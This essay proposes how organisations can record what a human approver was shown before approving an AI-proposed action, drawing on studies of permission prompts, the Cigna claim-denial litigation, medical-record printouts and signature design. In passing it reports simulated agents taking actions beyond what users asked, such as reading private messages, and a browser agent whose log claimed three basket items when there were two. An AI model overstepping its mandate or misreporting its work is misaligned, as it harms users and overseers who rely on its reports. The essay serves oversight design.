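What people approve depends on more than the wording of the prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

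One group decided on every action. A second group decided on only ten, because a model automatically allowed the other eight, which were harmless. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. All three groups saw the same descriptions.

When prompted about an excessive action, people approved it 40% of the time in the group that decided everything, 46% in the group with the model, and 67% in the group that had set rules. The last figure is not strictly comparable, because those people saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask". But the share of all excessive actions they blocked was also 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group that decided everything (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan registered the main analysis in advance, though some later recruits went straight into the rule-setting group instead of being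 assigned at random.

People in the three groups felt about equally in control. So if a caseworker later said she had been in control, that would be weak evidence of how carefully she had checked a proposal.

### Long logs and short summaries

A fuller record of an agent's work can be too long to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. The software listed each step, with summaries in between. Among completed attempts, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe collections and ten of twelve ticket price comparisons. According to the log of the failed pizza order, the agent had added three items. The participant believed this, but the basket contained two.

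The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on 12 people. People found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations (a unit based on how much the results vary), but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). Twelve people are too few for precise estimates, but the caseworker saw only a shortened proposal, which could plausibly save time and give false confidence in the same way.

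People can also miss information that is on the screen. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate users. Eight said they switched between reading the agent's written plan and watching its live actions, and they often missed actions as a result. A complete screenshot would therefore include details that the participant never noticed.

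### Repeated prompts

The largest figures on repeated approval come from Anthropic, the developer of Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the program's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. Most of the commands are probably safe, but the gap suggests that "approved" can mean different things for a plan and for a single command.

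Anthropic also arranged a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start. The testers were not working on their own code. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most prompts with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

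Participants in independent studies were much more vigilant than Anthropic's testers. Hossain and colleagues' participants refused 45% of unsafe requests even on the barest screen, and Yan's refused 60% of excessive actions when they had to decide on every action. The difference may come as much from the set-up as from who ran the study. In the independent studies, judging requests was the whole task and bad requests were common, while Anthropic's testers met one bad request in the middle of other work. The caseworker's situation is probably closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

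*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Agreement can also rise over months. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Like a high approval rate among caseworkers, the drop could reflect complacency or good advice.

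According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Auto-approval contributed to the file damage in 80 of the 290 reports. When an action runs under a standing rule, nobody approves it at that moment, so recording it as "approved by user" would be misleading.

### Fields for the caseworker's approval

These effects lead to the following fields, with invented entries for 4 March. The last column shows how well the evidence supports each one.

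| Field | Entry | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Text and layout shown | A 40-word summary without the employer's name | Fairly good for the facts shown, uncertain for their arrangement |
| Evidence available, and whether she opened it | The register entry, unopened | An inference from the studies of logs and summaries |
| Order of presentation | Proposal visible from the start, no earlier judgment entered | One small study of experts, mixed results with lay people |
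| Confidence as displayed | "High" | No experiment here isolates it |
| Explanation as displayed | "Income mismatch" | Conflicting |
| Named source of the proposal | "Proposed by the system" | One study, of breast screening |
| Approval rule in force | A caseworker must approve every stop | One study, with partly non-random groups |
| Position in the session | 63rd proposal of the day, after 61 approvals and one refusal | Mainly a developer's figures |
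| Time on screen | 9 seconds | Varies with the display, but does not measure attention |
| What she knew about the record | The office had told staff that it logs refusals | Five radiologists |

The time on screen needs the most careful interpretation. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a caseworker can read 36 words in nine seconds, which covers most of the summary but not the summary and the register entry together. The time is therefore informative only alongside a record of what there was to read. A long time is weaker evidence than a short one, because the caseworker may have answered the telephone with the proposal open. If she knows that the office measures the time, she can also wait before pressing "approve".

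## How to record what the approver saw

An organisation can have an approval on file but be unable to show what the approver based it on. Disputes about this have reached the courts in cases involving refused insurance claims and printed medical records.

### Approvals on file at Cigna

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica described how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, refused claims through a process the company calls PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"). Software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the test or treatment medically necessary. If it isn't, the software sends the claim to a company doctor, who can refuse payment.

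Former employees said the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took about ten seconds. Company documents showed more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total.

One refused claim was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, a doctor, received a letter signed by a Cigna medical director. The letter showed who had refused the claim but not what the director had looked at. An independent reviewer later found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

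Cigna replied that the story was full of factual errors. It says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way, and that medical directors review the mismatches. The 94% figure does little to resolve the dispute, which is about how the doctors handled the other 6%.

Patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. In the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients allege "superficial rubber-stamping". Cigna answers that its directors could approve a refusal after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information", and that the figure of 1.2 seconds is wrong. But two former Cigna doctors had told ProPublica that the claims lacked basic information such as the patient's gender. The dispute is therefore partly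 about what the doctors were shown and partly about how long they looked at it.

In March 2025 the judge dismissed the patients' main claim, for the benefits themselves. *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (Courthouse News, 2025) reports that he let some of them continue with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, given Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in the same case records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, when the lawyers were still questioning its witnesses. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October the patients asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members.

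A saved copy of the doctor's screen for each refused claim would settle any dispute between the parties over whether the screen showed the coverage policy and the diagnosis code. It would not show whether the doctor had read them.

### Printed records that differ from the screen

*Miller v Sauberman* (Madden, 2018), a ruling by a New York judge, shows why an organisation cannot always rely on printing the record later. A patient claimed that he had developed severe bed sores at a rehabilitation centre in 2014 and that the centre had not treated them properly. His lawyer received copies of his electronic record at different times. On the doctor's note for the day he arrived, the item "Pressure Ulcer" had "No" ticked in one version, both "No" and "Yes" in another, and neither in a third. The judge compared two of the versions and found that this item differed on 11 dates.

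The centre's chief information officer said nobody had found out why some fields printed differently from how they looked on screen. An audit report on the notes listed no changes. The centre's lawyer suggested that the "x" had "migrated" from one box to the other, which Madden thought unlikely.

A fault in the printing software could have changed the printouts without changing the stored data, in which case the audit report would be correct. But the printouts and the report would have looked the same if somebody had altered the note and the log had missed it. An image of the doctor's screen from 2014 would have helped the court tell which had happened.

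Madden ordered the centre to produce the metadata for the doctors' notes, meaning the stored details of who changed what and when. The company that maintained the records had estimated that extracting metadata for the patient's whole file would cost about $250,000, because the software was discontinued and nobody there regularly worked on it. If the centre did not comply, it could use only the version the patient had received before he sued.

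Lawyers and expert witnesses say such mismatches are common, but they mainly see cases that end in a dispute. In *Caution*, an article for hospital risk managers, the attorney Michael Moroney says what clinicians read on the screen is often "vastly different" from the paper version. *EP Defendants Need Forensic IT Experts to Explain EMRs* describes a lawsuit in which the printed chart wrongly suggested that an emergency physician had ordered a drug despite a recorded allergy. An expert witness in Crowell & Moring's *Legal records lurking in EHRs add new wrinkle to malpractice lawsuits* says doctors find it hard to testify because the printout isn't what they saw when they made their decisions.

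Some of these differences are deliberate. *Care Plan Templates in Adult Community Mental Health Teams*, an evaluation of forms in England and Wales, explains that some health trusts print a care plan as it appears on screen, while others put the data into a separately designed report that can leave items out.

Inspecting the live system later doesn't establish what the approver saw either. According to Bricker Graydon's *Kentucky court allows on-site inspection of electronic medical records in malpractice case*, a court let a plaintiff inspect a hospital's record system in person but refused a request to create a test patient in it. An inspection shows how the software displays the record today, perhaps after several updates, and without a test patient the visitor cannot test how it handles a particular entry.

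### Designs that tie consent to a display

Approval screens have also shown people something other than what the software then carried out. Designers of digital signatures have worked on this problem since the 1990s. Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* credits the company's founder, Peter Landrock, and its technology chief, Torben Pedersen, with coining the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in 1998. The phrase describes a system that can demonstrate that the text on the signer's screen is authentic, and lets the person sign only if nobody has tampered with the document.

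Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the phrase "intrinsically wrong" in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*. A digital signature covers the bits of a file, but the signer sees only one possible representation of them. Another program might use a different font, hide a comment or leave out a column. A signature on the benefits office's stored data would therefore be weak evidence of what the caseworker had on her screen.

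One remedy is to sign the display rules as well as the data. Scheibelhofer, in *What You See Is What You Sign*, proposes signing the stylesheets for documents in XML, a format that can keep content separate from appearance. Because the stylesheet sets the appearance, someone who has both the signed data and the signed stylesheet can rebuild the display. Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, instead restrict what the document can contain, and their method works directly only for plain characters. They also warn that signing on a general-purpose computer is untrustworthy in principle, because it is extremely difficult in practice to check that the machine is sound. The caseworker uses such a computer, so the office can collect good evidence of what it displayed, but not absolute proof.

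Payment law avoids much of this difficulty by protecting only the facts that matter most. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers online payments. In the UK version, the Financial Conduct Authority's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*, the payer must know the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment must be specific to both. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, any change to either invalidates the code. If a customer approves a payment of 50 euros to a gas company and the bank receives an instruction for 500, the code no longer works. The payment company must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering at every stage.

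This article prevents wrong payments but does not require the bank to keep a copy of the screen. A benefits office needs to prevent wrong payments and keep a copy, because its disputes are often about the reasons for an action as well as the amount.

The Clinical Document Architecture, a format for clinical notes from the health data standards body Health Level Seven (HL7), separates the readable text that a clinician vouches for from the coded data that computers use. Anyone who receives the document must be able to display that text predictably with ordinary software, which would have helped with the conflicting printouts in New York. The format preserves what the clinician signed, but not the alerts and test results that were on the screen at the time.

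Annex 6 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation requires some aeroplanes to carry a crash-protected recorder that captures what the crew's electronic displays show and how the crew use switches and selectors. The requirement applies to aeroplanes over 27,000 kilograms whose makers applied for design approval on or after 1 January 2023, so it does not cover designs already in service then. Investigators can use the recording to establish whether a warning was visible before a pilot moved a lever. A tribunal would want to know something very similar about the caseworker.

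*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a signed record for code that AI agents write, but the record has no field for what the human reviewer saw. Kainan and Hershman both work for JFrog, a company that sells tools for distributing software. They want an auditor to be able to find out whether the agents had seen the guidelines they needed. Their format requires an accountable owner, but the names of human reviewers are optional. In their example, the owner and the reviewer are the same person.

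### Screenshot, saved page or stored data

The benefits office could save what the caseworker saw as a screenshot, a copy of the web page, or the data on the screen and the version of the template that arranged them. The sizes in this table are assumptions for a simple casework screen.

| | Screenshot | Saved page | Data with template version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Exact for the visible area at one moment | Close, but the layout can shift in another browser | Depends on the software that rebuilds the screen |
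| Size | 300 kilobytes | 50 kilobytes | 3 kilobytes |
| Searching | Needs text recognition | Easy | Easiest, because every value has a name |
| Privacy | May capture other windows or another claimant's file | May contain data that the page held but did not display | Staff can restrict or remove single values |
| Typical failure | Misses text below the edge and panels that she opened and closed | Loads new pictures or figures when someone reopens it | The template is lost, or fetches today's data instead of March's |

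With 10,000 approvals a day, the screenshots would take about 1,100 gigabytes a year, the saved pages about 180 and the data about 11.

Stored data would be the best basis because the office can search them for every claimant whose caseworker saw the same faulty register entry, but they are the least direct evidence of the display. The National Law Journal's *Electronic Health Records Pose Several Challenges* warns that a health record changes continually, so a hospital that produces the same data twice, a few months apart, can get two versions that don't match. The office therefore has to save the values themselves, not a link to the live file. It must also keep the template, fonts and display software for as long as claimants can bring challenges.

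A saved web page has a different weakness, because it often contains text that stays hidden until the user opens a panel. If the employer's name were in a closed panel, an investigator who searched the saved page would find it and might conclude that the caseworker had seen it. The software should therefore save the page as the browser displayed it, with scripts switched off, and record the window size, the scroll position and which panels were open.

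For serious outcomes, the office could also save a screenshot of just the approval window. If 500 of the 10,000 daily approvals stop a payment, their screenshots would take up about 55 gigabytes a year. For the other approvals, screenshots of a daily sample could reveal faults in the software that rebuilds the screens. If a fault affects 2% of screens, a random sample of 100 has about an 87% chance of including at least one affected screen (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

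Whichever form the office chooses, the software has to capture it in the caseworker's browser. The server can record only what it sent, and the caseworker may have zoomed in until the last line was no longer visible. The office should also run an invented claimant through each new template on the day of its release and keep the image, so that anyone can later rebuild the screen and compare it with the original. An outsider might not get permission to run such a test during a lawsuit, as the plaintiff in Kentucky found.

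Some facts about the caseworker's situation are easy to save at the time but hard to reconstruct later. The benefits office could save the length of the caseworker's queue, for example, as one number. Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, had to reconstruct how full doctors' electronic inboxes had been when particular alerts arrived. They assembled every message from the year before each alert and removed those the doctor had already dealt with. To work out what the log's codes meant, they created simulated patients, had a doctor click through the records and looked for the traces this left.

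### The approval record for 4 March

The approval record for the stopped payment could look like this, with invented details.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content shown | "The payroll register shows monthly earnings of 600 that the claimant has not declared. The earnings limit is 400. The claimant's last declaration, in January, lists no earnings. No explanation is on file. The system proposes to stop the payment." Labels: "Income mismatch", "High". Template 12 |
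| Available but unopened | The register entry, one click away, with the employer's name |
| Cut off or left out | The last two lines of her declaration, below the edge of the window. The employer's name, which the full proposal contained and the summary did not |
| Advice and its source | Proposal by "claude-sonnet-4-6, reported by provider". Summary by a second language model. On the screen, both appeared as "Proposed by the system" |
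| Options and default | "Approve" (selected in advance), "Ask for payslips", "Refuse" (requires a written reason) |
| Times, in UTC | Screen complete at 14:06:11, "Approve" pressed at 14:06:20 |
| Edits | None. She could have changed the start date |
| Identity and authority | Caseworker 218, signed in with a staff card at 13:02. May stop or refuse to stop payments of up to 1,000 a month |
| Action approved | Operation 48213: stop claim 7719, 520 a month, from 5 March |
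| Link | Digest of the display, digest of the action, and a signature over both |

The second and third rows are separate because different people are responsible for them. The caseworker chose not to open the register entry. A designer decided how much of the declaration fitted in the window. The second language model dropped the employer's name, and the caseworker could not have known that the full proposal contained it. If the record said only "employer's name not seen", a tribunal might put all the blame on her.

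The options shown to the approver matter too. This caseworker could approve by pressing one key but had to write an explanation to refuse. An office that keeps only the result would have no evidence that refusing took more effort, and it could not reconstruct the buttons after a redesign.

The approver's name alone doesn't establish who gave the approval. In the satirical article *Electronic health records*, Victoroff (2012) imagines a nurse explaining that whoever logs in first gets their name attached to everything done on that computer all day. Shared computers are a real problem, and the time and method of signing in help to show who was at the keyboard. The entry on the approver's authority helps to show whether the approval counts as human involvement under the GDPR.

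If she had changed the start date to 1 April, the record would need both dates, and the software would have to show her the revised action before she approved it. Otherwise, her correction would make the action differ from the saved display.

### Checking the action before it happens

The last two rows of the record let the payment system confirm that it is about to do what the caseworker approved. The check works as follows:

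1. Before the screen appears, the casework software writes the proposed instruction in a standard form: operation number, claim, action, amount and start date.
2. It takes the amount and date on the screen from that instruction, not from a separate copy in the case file.
3. When the caseworker presses "approve", a separate approval service computes a digest A of the instruction and a digest D of the saved display. It signs A and D together with her identity and the time.
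4. The payment system receives the instruction and the signed approval. It computes the digest of the instruction again and compares it with A. It also checks the signature and confirms that nobody has used this operation number before.
5. If everything matches, it stops the payment. If anything differs, it holds the instruction and reports an error.

Suppose the payment system collects its instructions at midnight, and at 5 p.m. a colleague adds a housing supplement of 90 a month to the claim. A fault makes the casework software rebuild the instruction from the current file. The instruction now reads "stop 610 a month", but the caseworker approved "stop 520 a month". Its digest no longer matches A, so the payment system holds it. The caseworker then gets a new screen showing the new amount and can decide whether to stop the supplement as well. The office keeps a record of the failed attempt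 because the same fault may have affected other claims.

A digest without a signature would be much weaker, because the faulty software could compute a new digest that matched the changed instruction and send the two together. The casework software therefore must not have the approval service's signing key.

Step 2 matters just as much. If the screen showed 520 but the instruction contained 610 from the start, A would be the digest of the instruction for 610, and the payment system would find no difference. The signature would link a misleading display to the action that followed it. To catch this, the approval service can read the amount from the saved page and compare it with the instruction before signing.

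None of this would have saved the claimant's payment in March, because the payment system did what the caseworker had approved. But the office could at least rule out a changed instruction and examine what the caseworker had been shown.

### Approving many operations at once

A caseworker may get a list of 40 proposed stops with a single "approve all" button. Under the EU's payment rules, the authentication code for a batch of payments must be specific to the total amount and to the payees. In *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, a page of questions to the European Banking Authority, someone asks whether the payer must be made aware of every payee in the batch.

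For benefits, the digest has to cover every row with its own amount, action and date, because the total and the names are not enough to detect some errors. If a fault swaps two claimants' amounts, so that one instruction is for 380 instead of 520 and the other is for 520 instead of 380, the total and the 40 names stay the same.

The office can do this without exposing one claimant's data to another. It adds a random number to each row, computes a digest of each result, and then computes a digest of the list of 40 digests. If a claimant challenges the decision on her claim, the office gives her her full row, its random number, and the digests of the other 39 rows, which total 2,496 characters at 64 characters each. She or her lawyer can then recompute the digest of the whole list and confirm that her row was in it.

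Each claimant's record should also show where the claim was in the batch. Suppose the window shows 12 rows at a time and the caseworker presses "approve all" without scrolling. The claimant in row 17 then has an approval on file for a proposal that never appeared on the screen. If the record contains only "approved by caseworker 218 at 14:06:20", it looks the same as if the caseworker had studied the proposal for an hour. The office needs to record which rows were visible, any scrolling, which files the caseworker opened, and whether the caseworker could have removed one row and approved the rest. It should also take care when recording time per case, since nine seconds spent on 40 proposals is less than a quarter of a second each.

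### Permissions that approve later actions

With a standing permission, a person approves a kind of action in advance and the software then acts alone. A manager at the benefits office might allow the software to stop any supplement of up to 100 a month when the register shows that the claimant has moved. The record of each such operation should name this rule instead of an approver.

The record of the rule should contain what an ordinary approval record contains, including the screen on which the manager set the rule, along with the rule's limits, version and expiry date. The record of each later operation should identify that version and list the facts that made the rule apply, such as the supplement of 80 a month and the new address. If the manager raises the limit to 200 in June, an investigator can still tell that a stop in May was made when the limit was 100.

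*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that every important action by an agent should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. Its review of 89 sources found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. The paper recommends checking each action as it happens instead of relying on one broad permission from the start.

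They also identify limits on the combined effect of permitted actions as a gap in existing systems. Under the manager's rule, each stop is worth at most 100 a month, but if a fault in the register marks 3,000 claimants as having moved, the software could stop payments worth up to 300,000 a month in one night without breaking the rule. The manager approved the limit on each stop and probably never considered that total. A running total in each operation record, with a daily ceiling at which the software must ask a person, would stop the fault earlier. It would also show how far the software had gone beyond what the manager had in mind.

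### A record of the display is not a record of understanding

A sceptic could say that these records prove only what was on a screen. Victoroff makes this point about signatures by imagining how different people understand them. A lawyer suing a doctor treats the signature as a promise that the doctor verified every word, while a junior doctor treats it as a ritual that keeps the work moving. Victoroff calls these examples burlesque but considers the confusion real.

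The objection is correct, and the office should not write "caseworker considered the evidence" when it knows only that the evidence was available. But the office can still use the record to rule things out. If the employer's name was never on the screen and the caseworker never opened the register entry, she could hardly have compared the names unless she knew the employer's name from somewhere else. Nobody could draw as firm a conclusion from a record showing that the name did appear.

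Records of what people did next can add to this. Amroze and colleagues studied 799 alerts about older patients' medicines, sent to the inboxes of 75 primary care doctors. The logs identified who opened each alert, and someone other than the intended doctor opened 172 of them. The intended doctor opened 616 alerts with usable data, and went straight on to the patient's record after 208 of these. For the others, the doctor stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds. The researchers could tell when a doctor had acted promptly, but acknowledge that it is hard to prove that the alert caused the action. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* notes that audit logs record when the software showed a clinician a note, which lawyers can use in malpractice cases.

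The office could ask the caseworker to write a sentence explaining why she agrees. A specific sentence, such as "employer matches the one on her 2024 claim", would be better evidence of thought than any measurement of time. But caseworkers with long queues may soon paste the same sentence into every case. The office could require the sentence only for stops above a certain amount, and count how often the wording repeats.

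### Watching the caseworker

An office can also use the same record to monitor staff, and could easily misuse it. According to ProPublica, Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Cigna says its directors have no incentive to deny claims, but a doctor who sees such a scorecard may reasonably conclude that speed matters. If a benefits office starts measuring time on screen to account for its decisions, its caseworkers could end up competing to be quick.

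Company counts of this kind were also part of ProPublica's evidence about the process. Deleting all measures of speed would protect staff from pressure, but it would also protect managers who set an impossible workload. It makes more sense to restrict who can use the data and for what:

- The software captures only the approval window, with no camera, no recording of other programs and no log of individual keystrokes.
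- Staff who handle a challenge can open the approval record for that case. The caseworker can open it too.
- Managers see times only for whole teams, and a written rule bars them from using individual times in performance reviews.
- If a team's median time falls to two seconds, the office first examines the screen and the workload, and only then looks at individuals.

Because of these limits, a single caseworker who approves everything without reading may go unnoticed in a team's average until a claimant complains. The office could reduce that risk by having a second person review a random sample of approvals without knowing who made them.

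The office should keep its instructions to staff with the approval records. If managers expected 300 proposals in a seven-hour day, the caseworker had 84 seconds for each one, including opening and reading the file. With that figure and the image of her screen, a tribunal could see that the summary omitted the employer's name and that she had little time to look for it. If the office had kept only her name and the word "approved", her memory would be her only evidence of both.
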